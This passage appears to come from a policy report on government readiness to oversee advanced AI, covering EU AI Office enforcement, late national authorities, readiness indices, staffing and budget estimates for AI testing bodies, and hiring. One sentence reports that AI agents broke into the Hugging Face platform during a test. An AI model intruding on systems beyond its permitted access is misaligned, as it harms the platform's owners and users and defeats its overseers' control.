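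During that year the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, which were meetings with providers about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission called these dialogues its first tool of choice and said they would continue after August. They depended on providers' cooperation, which was limited in the case of Anthropic's model Mythos. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reported that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access to its models. OpenAI had offered access to its cybersecurity model on its own initiative. However, Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In the same article, Virkkunen said that information requests and, where necessary, access to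 models would become mandatory only in August.

A year without enforcement gave companies time to prepare and the AI Office time to learn how they worked. But if a model raised concern during that year, the Commission could only make requests. In July, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the incident.

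Several items on the checklist were in place when the powers took effect. The AI Office had a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. A panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting, and channels for complaints and whistleblowers existed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission could also order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.

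The AI Office almost certainly first used these powers on 24 August, 22 days after they began, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but on 26 August Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies had already received them. Some requests may have gone out later, which could explain the discrepancy.

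One kind of request asked developers about the safety and security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. In October Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The form was titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

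The AI Office was thus ready to ask questions. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would be harder and would need a procedure that stands up in court. The Commission has consulted on draft rules that cover how providers must give access to a model, how to judge whether an outside expert is independent, and when the Commission may order interim measures because of a risk of serious damage, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Such rules would supply the written part of the last item on the checklist. A rehearsal with a real provider, using an invented incident, could show whether people can follow them over a weekend.

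Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. Requests to more than 30 companies about training data spread its attention more widely, but they were an easy place to start because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary.

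### Late national authorities

The Act's other track depends on the member states. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates the notified bodies.

Most governments missed the deadline. Shortly afterwards, ECO's *Portugal is not alone* counted seven countries that had appointed a regulator, which left 20 late. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's public list of national contact points had eight entries by March 2026. In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that nine countries had named both authorities and six had named none. The other 12 had a draft law, an announcement or only one authority. In November 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Politico report,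 put the number of late countries at 16. Six of them had chosen no authority and ten had made only provisional decisions.

| When | Source | Criterion | Countries meeting it, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after August 2025 | ECO | Regulator appointed | 7 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | Contact point on the Commission's list | 8 |
| June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Both authorities named | 9 |
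| November 2026 | 72news.ru | Not among the 16 late countries | 11 |

The criteria differ and the totals could easily be out by one or two, so the rise from seven to 11 is only a rough measure of progress. ECO's seven included Latvia and Luxembourg, where the Future of Life Institute still found only proposals ten months later. The November report lists Hungary among the six countries without an authority, although the Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 government decree that named both authorities.

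Part of the delay comes from waiting for parliaments to pass new laws. Germany's cabinet adopted a draft law in February 2026 that still had to pass both chambers, and Poland's lower house voted for its own in June. Naming an existing body is much easier when the job needs no new law. All 27 countries had identified the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act, and in most countries these were existing bodies such as data protection offices or ombudsmen.

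Ireland had already named its own authorities, but in comments the Council of the EU collected in early 2026, it supported a German suggestion to extend the deadline or temporarily hold off legal action against countries that missed it. In November, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against the governments that were still late.

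This lateness matters more for some rules than for others. For high-risk systems, the postponement to December 2027 and August 2028 gave market surveillance authorities slack, in the sense of the worked example above. Notifying authorities have less, because outside assessors cannot start until an authority has designated them. The transparency rules leave no slack, because they have required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce these rules for systems outside the AI Office's remit, so in a country without an authority, no national regulator is clearly responsible for stopping a company that breaks them.

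Even a completed appointment is only modest evidence of readiness, because a government can satisfy the first two rows of the checklist with a one-page decree that gives an existing agency a new task but no staff to do it. The Act also requires national authorities to be independent and to have adequate money, staff and technical resources.

### Do readiness scores predict performance?

A checklist makes it easy to rank institutions by how many items they tick. People in public health have done this on a large scale, and a pandemic then tested their ranking.

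In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions covered preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, the health system, compliance with international norms, and wider political and environmental risks. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain ranked second with 77.9. By the end of 2020 both countries had some of the highest recorded COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

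Early studies found that the scores were of little use as a forecast. Haider and colleagues reported in 2020 that neither the index nor the World Health Organization's preparedness scores were correlated with how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died of it. Abbey and colleagues compared wealthy countries' rankings with their results that year and also found that the index did not predict them. Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had recorded more cases and deaths.

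Raw death counts can produce such a reversal even where preparation helped. Take two invented countries and a disease that, without any countermeasures, kills 10 in every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 in every 100,000 older people. In the first country, 20% of people are 65 or over, so the expected death rate is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 208 per 100,000

In the second, where only 5% are that old, it is:

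0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 per 100,000

Suppose that good preparation halves deaths at every age in the first country. It still loses 104 people per 100,000, nearly twice as many as the unprepared second country. If the second country also records only a third of its deaths, the official figures are 104 and about 20. The prepared country's death rate then seems about five times as high, even though preparation saved half of those who would have died there.

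Ledesma and colleagues corrected for these distortions in a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*. They used excess mortality, the number of deaths above that expected from earlier years, which includes COVID-19 deaths that doctors never recorded. They then divided it by the deaths expected from each country's age structure, so that countries with older populations were not penalized. They found that countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality, though the United States remained an outlier, with far more deaths than its score would suggest.

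This is better evidence than the early comparisons, but it does not settle the question. Some of the people who ran the study had helped create the index. Rich countries also tend to score well and can afford hospitals, vaccines and paid sick leave, so it is hard to separate the effect of preparation from that of wealth. And a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, adjusted for age and other factors and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted the government and each other more, and where there was less corruption. The two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain part of the disagreement.

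The index seems to have captured capacities that probably helped, but missed much of what determined whether governments used them well and whether people followed their advice. The American result suggests that a high total does not reliably predict how one country will perform. CAISI's experience in 2026 was partly similar, in that the government had capable testers but made little use of them.

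For an AI institution, individual gaps are therefore more informative than a total score. CISA cannot test a model it has no access to, however well it scores on the other items. A complete checklist is weaker evidence of readiness, because people still have to choose to use what they have. Even a gap does not always prevent action. UK AISI gets vulnerabilities fixed without regulatory powers, and the Commerce Department found an export-control power when it wanted one.

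### What AI-readiness indices measure

Most existing indices of national AI readiness don't measure whether institutions are ready to act on AI risk. For example, the consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition, in which the United States again came first, scored 188 governments on 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The indicators included whether a country had a national AI strategy, how large its technology companies were and how good its internet connections were.

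The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies. It combines measures of digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation and ethics to show which economies are in a position to benefit from AI.

These are sensible things to measure, and some help with safety indirectly. For example, a country with many AI specialists has more people who could test a model. But neither index measures how long before release the government receives a model, or who must read the test results. A country could raise its score by building data centres and opening its public data, even if its testing unit had no director.

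Policy advice uses "readiness" just as loosely. The America First Policy Institute's readiness agenda covers talent, adoption and strategic foresight, and only the last deals mainly with understanding what AI systems may do. The Institute for Progress uses "readiness" to mean the ability to anticipate new capabilities, prepare for them and respond, which is much closer to the checklist. Anyone who cites a readiness ranking in an argument about safety should say which of these meanings the ranking uses.

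Researchers cannot yet test an AI-readiness score as thoroughly as they tested the health index during COVID-19, because there is no agreed outcome to compare it with. Governments could use delays as that outcome, recording the days between a model's release and each agency's access to it, or between an incident and the first formal request for information. The EU's member states would make a useful sample, since they have the same duties but named their authorities at different times. If the states that named theirs early also deal with their first complaints faster, that would be some evidence that naming an authority early matters. But well-run governments might do both, so researchers would struggle to separate preparation from general competence, as they did with the health index.

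## Working out how many staff a body needs

When a government gives an agency a new task, someone has to work out how many people it needs. An analyst can do this by listing the work involved, estimating the hours each part takes and converting the hours into people. The analyst then adds up the cost of those people, their computing power and outside contracts. Many budgets instead start from what the agency received last year.

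### From tasks to people

Suppose a national centre tests AI models. The figures in this table are invented.

| Task | Times a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new model | 12 | 2,400 | 28,800 |
| Build a new test | 3 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Check a developer's safety report | 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Assess an urgent incident | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Brief officials | 100 | 6 | 600 |
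| All tasks | | | 52,000 |

An employer pays a full-time employee for about 2,080 hours a year. Holidays, illness, training and administration might leave 1,500 of those for the listed tasks. The 52,000 hours of work would then require about 35 technical employees if they are always busy. But a team with no spare time builds up long queues, as the earlier calculations showed. If managers fill only 80% of the available hours, the centre needs 44 technical employees. With one support employee for every eight of them, it needs 50 people in all.

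The number of staff depends most on how many hours it takes to test one model, which is also the figure a new centre knows least about. If a test takes 4,800 hours instead of 2,400, the centre needs 77 people instead of 50. The Institute for Progress pointed out that besides running the software, evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up in which a model performs best. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see, for example, whether it failed only because the question was flawed.

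The Institute for Progress expects that a centre's first tests could run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could build them first and then move to other tasks. That seems optimistic for cyber tests such as Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra beat in every run. If tests become obsolete that quickly, the centre will keep needing the 18,000 hours for building them.

### What one employee costs

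The Institute for Progress used this approach in 2026 to estimate what CAISI would need for the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. It started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, a ratio it took from NIST's accounts, which gives about $350,000. It then added 10% for other overhead. On top of that sum, it added 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing power:

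$350,000 × 1.10 = $385,000

$385,000 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

The $454,000 is arithmetic from the published percentages. It gives a rough way to convert any proposed budget into people.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress counts $15 million because it adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. H.R. 9363, a House bill to establish CAISI in law, included $20 million a year when a committee approved it. Its sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million.

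| Budget | Amount a year | People at $454,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| 2026 appropriation plus loan | $15 million | 33 |
| H.R. 9363, as approved in committee | $20 million | 44 |
| Limited centre, Institute for Progress | $26 million | 57 |
| Administration's 2027 request | $27 million | 59 |
| Full centre, Institute for Progress | $84 million | 185 |
| Obernolte's estimate | $100 million | 220 |

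The figures in the last column are calculated and are not counts of CAISI's actual staff. The Institute for Progress acknowledged that the flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers.

The limited centre would run its core tests on new American and foreign models, checking for instance whether they can help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and send a small team to international standards bodies. It would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies. The full centre would carry out every task in the plan. Its four groups of tasks would cost $52 million: $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government, $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring and running tests, and $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries.

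If that $52 million covers only people, adding one support employee for every six to ten others and then the percentages above gives $74 million to $79 million. The published total is "up to $84 million", so the estimate must include more support staff or other costs than those ratios imply. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty about how many staff are needed. For instance, the Institute for Progress regards finding hidden backdoors in models as an open research problem that could occupy many more people.

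### NIST's own estimate

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* provides a check on the think tank's figures, because NIST had to justify the administration's request post by post. NIST requested an extra $16.05 million for 34 new posts at CAISI, or about $472,000 per post, which is close to the think tank's $454,000.

The two estimates reach similar totals in different ways. NIST's average salary is about $146,000, a quarter less than the Institute for Progress assumed. Salaries make up 43% of the Institute's cost per person but 23% of NIST's request for the first year. NIST planned to spend more on other things, including $3 million on research contracts, $2.1 million on other outside services and $1.8 million on equipment. If NIST had to raise salaries to attract good candidates, it would have to cut some of that spending or leave posts empty.

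NIST also assumed that the new posts would be vacant for an average of three months in the first year, so 34 posts would provide only about 25 years of full-time work. People debating budgets often ignore this delay and assume that staff start work the day Congress approves the money.

The submission also links the money to output. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. The extra $16 million would therefore buy four more reports in 2027, at about $4 million each, and seven more in 2029, at about $2.3 million each. These are high estimates of the cost of a test, because the money would also pay for research and unpublished tests.

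The target counts published reports, so staffing alone would not meet it while publishing is halted. An approved budget also does not guarantee that posts will be filled. At the end of September, two of the unit's teams were not hiring, according to NIST (2026).

### Why American budget figures disagree

Federal Budget IQ reported that Congress set a minimum of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research in 2026, of which at most $10 million was for CAISI. Some sources mistakenly give the $55 million as CAISI's own budget.

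NIST's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave $28 million. The difference is most likely due to an adjustment for rising costs. NIST's total AI budget would rise by $17 million from its 2026 level, including just under $1 million for this adjustment. The $11 million starting point already seems to include the adjustment, so adding the full $17 million counts it twice.

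A request or a bill also doesn't guarantee funding. H.R. 9363 would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte proposed raising the bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. In September, none of the bills in the House's AI package had reached a floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By late November, the House legislation included $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

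The 2027 budget year began on 1 October, but the Commerce Department's funding was still a committee draft on 12 November, the date printed on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026).

### A larger centre with secure computers

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The yearly cost is between $840,000 and $1 million per technical employee, about twice the Institute for Progress figure.

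Part of the difference comes from dividing by technical staff alone, and the rest from the proposed centre's larger job. The centre would warn the president directly about urgent threats and have its own computers, protected against attacks by foreign governments. It would need these secure computers because some tests require a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model. The centre could use few chips by industry standards, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced ones. Most of the difficulty is in securing the computers, which would require new research as well as construction.

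An estimate of need therefore depends heavily on which tasks it includes. A centre that tests models on the developer's own computers needs far less money than one that holds copies of the weights. Both organisations were arguing for a larger CAISI, so they had little reason to leave tasks out. But a critic who thinks $84 million is too much can say which tasks to drop, which is harder with a round figure like $100 million.

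### Comparing Britain and the United States

The Federation of American Scientists put CAISI's budget at about a tenth of UK AISI's. It listed CAISI's $10 million a year beside the British institute's initial funding of £100 million, or about $125 million, but a yearly budget is a better comparison. In 2025 UK AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is 8.6 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, or 5.7 times the $15 million that includes the loan.

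The Institute for Progress used a much larger figure. It calculated that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does. Britain's figure is $86 million, so that result requires an American budget about ten times as large as the British one. Federal spending of roughly $7 trillion is only about four times Britain's total public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, which would give CAISI about $350 million. The ratio gets closer to ten if the British figure covers only departments' planned spending, which excludes items such as pensions and debt interest.

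A share of the budget reasonably reflects how much importance a government attaches to the work, but it is a poor measure of need because testing a model takes about the same effort in a large country as in a small one. Comparing the budgets directly is better for judging need, and by that comparison the full American centre, at $84 million, would be about as large as the British institute. The comparison is still approximate, since British salaries are lower and either body may get computing power or staff from other parts of government without paying for them.

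### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published staff numbers for the EU's AI Office range from about 35 to about 145, mainly because they cover different groups. Before the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, were in its AI safety unit, Agence Europe reported. In late July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, published by Dagens PS, then gave about 145 for the whole office and a researcher's estimate of about 35 for those overseeing the most powerful models.

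These numbers are roughly consistent. About a quarter of the office works on the safety of advanced models, and the difference between 36 and "over 40" could be due to departures or to whether a count includes managers and support staff.

ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 additional people on 31 July. It is harder to tell how they fit into the staff total. Adding them to the existing staff would give the office about 180 people, but the Swedish count of 145 came after the announcement, perhaps before the new employees had arrived. The article also called them a new team, and 38 is close to the size of the existing safety unit, so some people may appear in both counts. Until the Commission publishes a breakdown, it is safer to treat the 38 as announced posts and not add them to the total.

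Estimates of need are even rougher. Dagens PS wrote that the work would probably take more than 150 people but gave no calculation. The figure seems to refer to staff for the most powerful models, in which case the present team would have to at least quadruple. If it refers to the whole office, the office is already almost large enough.

The hours method can at least make such a claim easier to judge. At 1,500 hours each, 36 people have 54,000 hours a year. If they oversee 15 providers of advanced models (an invented number), each provider gets 3,600 hours, or the full-time work of two to three people. A team of 150 would have ten people per provider. Two or three people can probably read a company's safety documents and question its engineers, but they would struggle to also test each new model themselves unless outside experts did much of the work. So whether the office needs 150 people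 depends on how often the Commission intends to test models itself.

### Drug-review fees and speed

These estimates all assume that more money produces more staff and that more staff produce faster work. The long record of American drug regulation provides a way to test this. By the late 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, often took more than two years to do so. Drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained about the delay.

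The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required companies to pay the FDA fees, at first $100,000 for an application with clinical data, to fund drug reviews. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would complete 90% of ordinary reviews within 12 months and 90% of priority reviews within six months. It could meet a deadline by rejecting the drug or asking for more data, as well as by approving it.

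The US General Accounting Office (2002), in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities*, found that the FDA had 77% more people working on drug reviews than in 1992. The median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

Other changes could have shortened those times. Reviews were already getting faster before the law, partly under pressure from AIDS activists, and in 1992 the FDA introduced a quicker route for drugs against serious diseases. Companies may also have sent in better applications once they had to pay for each one. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) allowed for the earlier trend and concluded that the fee laws still produced a substantial further reduction.

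The money and the deadlines arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2003) compared approval times with staff numbers over a longer period and found that more staff meant faster approval, whether fees or taxes paid for them. This suggests that staffing accounted for much of the improvement and that an AI testing body could get the same benefit without charging fees. Fees also had a drawback, because the FDA could spend them only on drug reviews, and the General Accounting Office found that the FDA's other programmes had lost staff.

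The FDA had several advantages that an AI testing body may lack. It had reviewed drugs for decades, so new employees joined experienced colleagues and used established methods. It could also keep a drug off the market until it finished its review, which gave companies good reason to cooperate and to pay for faster reviews. CAISI cannot keep a model off the market, so a larger staff might finish its reports sooner without changing when a model is released. The drug record is good evidence that more funding speeds up reviews when the bottleneck is reviewers' time, but much weaker evidence for spending more where an institution lacks legal authority or an agreed test.

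### Whether deadlines made drugs less safe

Faster reviews are worth less if reviewers miss more dangers. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched up just before the new deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a severe warning on the label.

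Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or very large. Reviews may also run until the deadline because the drugs are difficult, in which case the deadline itself might not be the cause.

Three FDA employees, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, reported errors in the dataset in the same journal that year. They found no statistically significant link when they repeated the analysis with the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data but stood by the main finding. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that the rush had cut short discussion late in the review.

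Comparisons of the full periods before and after the law are less alarming. The General Accounting Office found that 3.10% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after it. Berndt and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference. These results do not contradict Carpenter's, because deadlines could have made rushed decisions worse while extra staff improved the rest. It seems likely that deadlines caused some rushed approvals, but it is much less clear that the law as a whole made drugs more dangerous.

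Slow reviews can also lead to deaths. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the years of life lost to drugs that were later withdrawn was 56,000.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would set a similar deadline. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each one and could take 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. When the FDA misses a deadline, by contrast, the drug stays off the market.

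Under the AI bill, a shortage of reviewers would therefore let developers release models before their reviews were complete. In the earlier queue example, a team that can test 10 models a quarter and receives 9 would finish only about 49% of its reviews within 60 days, so developers could release about half of their models without a completed review. To finish 90% in time, the team would need to be able to test about 12.5 models a quarter. If capacity grew in line with staff, it would have to hire 25% more people before the deadlines took effect.

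## Hiring and keeping technical staff

A funded post can stay empty because too few people have the skills, the pay puts off qualified people, or candidates take other jobs while they wait for a hiring decision. Some people who are hired leave soon after learning the work.

### The supply of specialists

Few people specialise in AI safety. Stephen McAleese, who counts the staff of AI safety organisations, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. The full American centre described earlier would need 185 people, equal to nearly a third of his technical total.

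The estimate is a year old and leaves out many security and machine-learning engineers who could learn to test models. A body that insists on previous safety experience has to choose from hundreds of people. It would have far more candidates if it accepted good engineers from other fields, but it would have to wait while they learn.

The AI Office can hire only EU citizens. In Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, described that pool as very small. Many European specialists move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The office also faces pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was a political wish and not a formal rule.

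### Pay at the AI Office and UK AISI

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027, covering technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology specialists would be in function group IV, the highest category of contract staff, where starting pay depends on experience.

| Relevant experience | Grade | Basic pay per month | Per year |
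|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | €53,400 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | €60,400 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,257 | €75,100 |

The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, publishes the first two monthly figures. The third is from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) and uses an earlier pay scale, which is about 3% lower. Staff pay EU tax instead of national income tax, and many who move from abroad receive an allowance, so the basic figures understate what these jobs are worth.

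Public bodies still pay far less than AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer. Even if the Commission doubled grade 14 pay, it would be only about a seventh of $1 million. No ordinary public pay scale can close that gap, so public bodies depend on people who want the work for other reasons, though those people can still compare one public employer with another.

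UK AISI has paid more than the AI Office. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000, or roughly €75,000 to €165,000. At the top level, around half of the pay was a "technical talent allowance" added to the civil-service salary, which let the institute pay more without changing the government's pay scale.

At least two AI Office employees moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. The posts are weak evidence that pay was the reason. People also moved the other way, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, one of the AI Office's early safety specialists.

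UK AISI also had more freedom in hiring. The government exempted it from much of the civil-service bureaucracy, and it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that within three months of its founding, UK AISI had hired people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. After more than 100 days, the AI Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The adviser's post was still vacant in autumn 2025, though the office has since filled it.

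The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, which must enforce a law and so needs lawyers and formal procedures as well as researchers. But that duty doesn't explain why the office took so long to hire a scientific adviser.

### From vacancy to first day

US federal agencies normally have to analyse a job, advertise it, assess the applicants and choose among them. Since October 2025, a committee in each agency has also had to approve every vacancy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). For all but the most junior posts, applicants must answer four essay questions, one of which asks how they would help advance the president's executive orders. That question may put off people who see model testing as non-political work. Agencies with special hiring powers can avoid some of these steps.

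According to MeriTalk, federal hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, and a May 2025 government plan required agencies to get that below 80. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides the 101 days into 55 before the candidate accepts an offer and 46 between acceptance and the first day.

Some of that time goes on finding out whether candidates can do the job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took 105 days on average to hire its IT managers. FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog’s own timeframes, OIG finds* reports that GAO's personnel staff attributed this to expert panels and repeated interviews. GAO's inspector general warned that good candidates might take other jobs while they waited. But dropping the expert panels could make it easier to hire the wrong person.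 The Federation of American Scientists found that in 90% of openly advertised competitions, federal agencies relied only on applicants' ratings of their own skills and a personnel officer's reading of their CVs. A personnel officer may be unable to tell from a CV whether someone can design a realistic cyber test.

Special hiring powers also help only if managers use them. About a quarter of federal hiring managers did not know which of these powers they had. The officials who could tell them were often new to their posts. In January 2026, nearly half the members of the council of federal personnel chiefs had served for less than a year, according to the CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

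Candidates for the AI Office join a database, and when a vacancy arises the Commission may invite the best matches to an interview or a multiple-choice test. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. Applications for the 2027 posts closed on 8 September 2026, so some successful applicants could wait more than a year to start. The posts depended on a budget that the EU had not yet agreed, and the Commission reserved the right to cancel the recruitment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs during earlier rounds.

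Work on weapons risks or with classified tests also requires a security clearance. Investigators check a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. In 2024 and 2025, American Top Secret clearances took around eight months on average. Many AI researchers have studied abroad or have foreign relatives and colleagues, which can lengthen the check. An agency can sometimes start new hires on unclassified work before they are cleared, but this is less useful if the main test is classified, like the benchmark in the June executive order.

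Conflict-of-interest rules also make it harder to hire people from AI companies. US criminal law bars federal employees from official work that affects their own financial interests. A researcher with shares in an AI developer may have to sell them or avoid work that affects the company. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, and an employee who leaves early may lose promised shares. A researcher who keeps their shares may be unable to work on the models they know best. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to posts at the EU's AI Office. EU staff must report any new job they take within two years of leaving, and their former institution can forbid or restrict the job if it conflicts with the institution's interests.

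### The staffing balance

How large a team becomes depends on how many people it hires and how long they stay. If the same share of the team leaves every year, then:

next year's headcount = this year's headcount + hires − (leaving rate × this year's headcount)

The headcount stops changing when the number of people who leave equals the number who join. At that point:

headcount = yearly hires / yearly leaving rate

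A body that hires 20 people and loses 25% of its staff each year eventually levels off at 80 people (20 / 0.25). If it starts with 30, it has about 52 after two years and 68 after five. If its budget covers 120 posts, 40 of them stay empty. To fill them all, it would have to hire 30 people a year or cut its annual loss of staff to about 17%.

If 25% of staff leave each year, people stay four years on average, so multiplying 20 hires a year by four years gives the same result, 80 staff. The average number of models in the testing queue was calculated the same way.

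Contract length limits how large a team can grow at a given rate of hiring. If everyone left after a two-year term, 20 hires a year would support a team of 40. The AI Office's contracts last one year at first, with extensions up to six years in total, so 20 hires a year could support at most 120 people. The actual number would be lower because some would leave early. Someone on a one-year contract with no certainty of an extension has good reason to keep looking for other work.

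Training reduces the useful size of the team further. Suppose each newcomer needs six months to become fully useful. A team of 80 whose members stay four years hires 20 people a year, so about 10 are in training at any time and 70 are fully trained. If members stay two years, the team hires 40 people a year, so about 20 are in training and 60 are fully trained. These figures exclude the time experienced staff spend teaching.

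By the same reasoning, faster hiring alone helps less than one might expect. If people stay four years and the agency starts looking for a replacement as soon as someone leaves, a 101-day search leaves each post empty about 6.5% of the time, or about five vacancies in a team with 80 posts. Meeting the 80-day target would fill about one of them. But if security clearance extends the wait to a year, a fifth of the posts are empty, and a faster process helps much more. Speed also helps when good candidates are withdrawing, because the agency then loses people as well as time.

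### Departures from the US government

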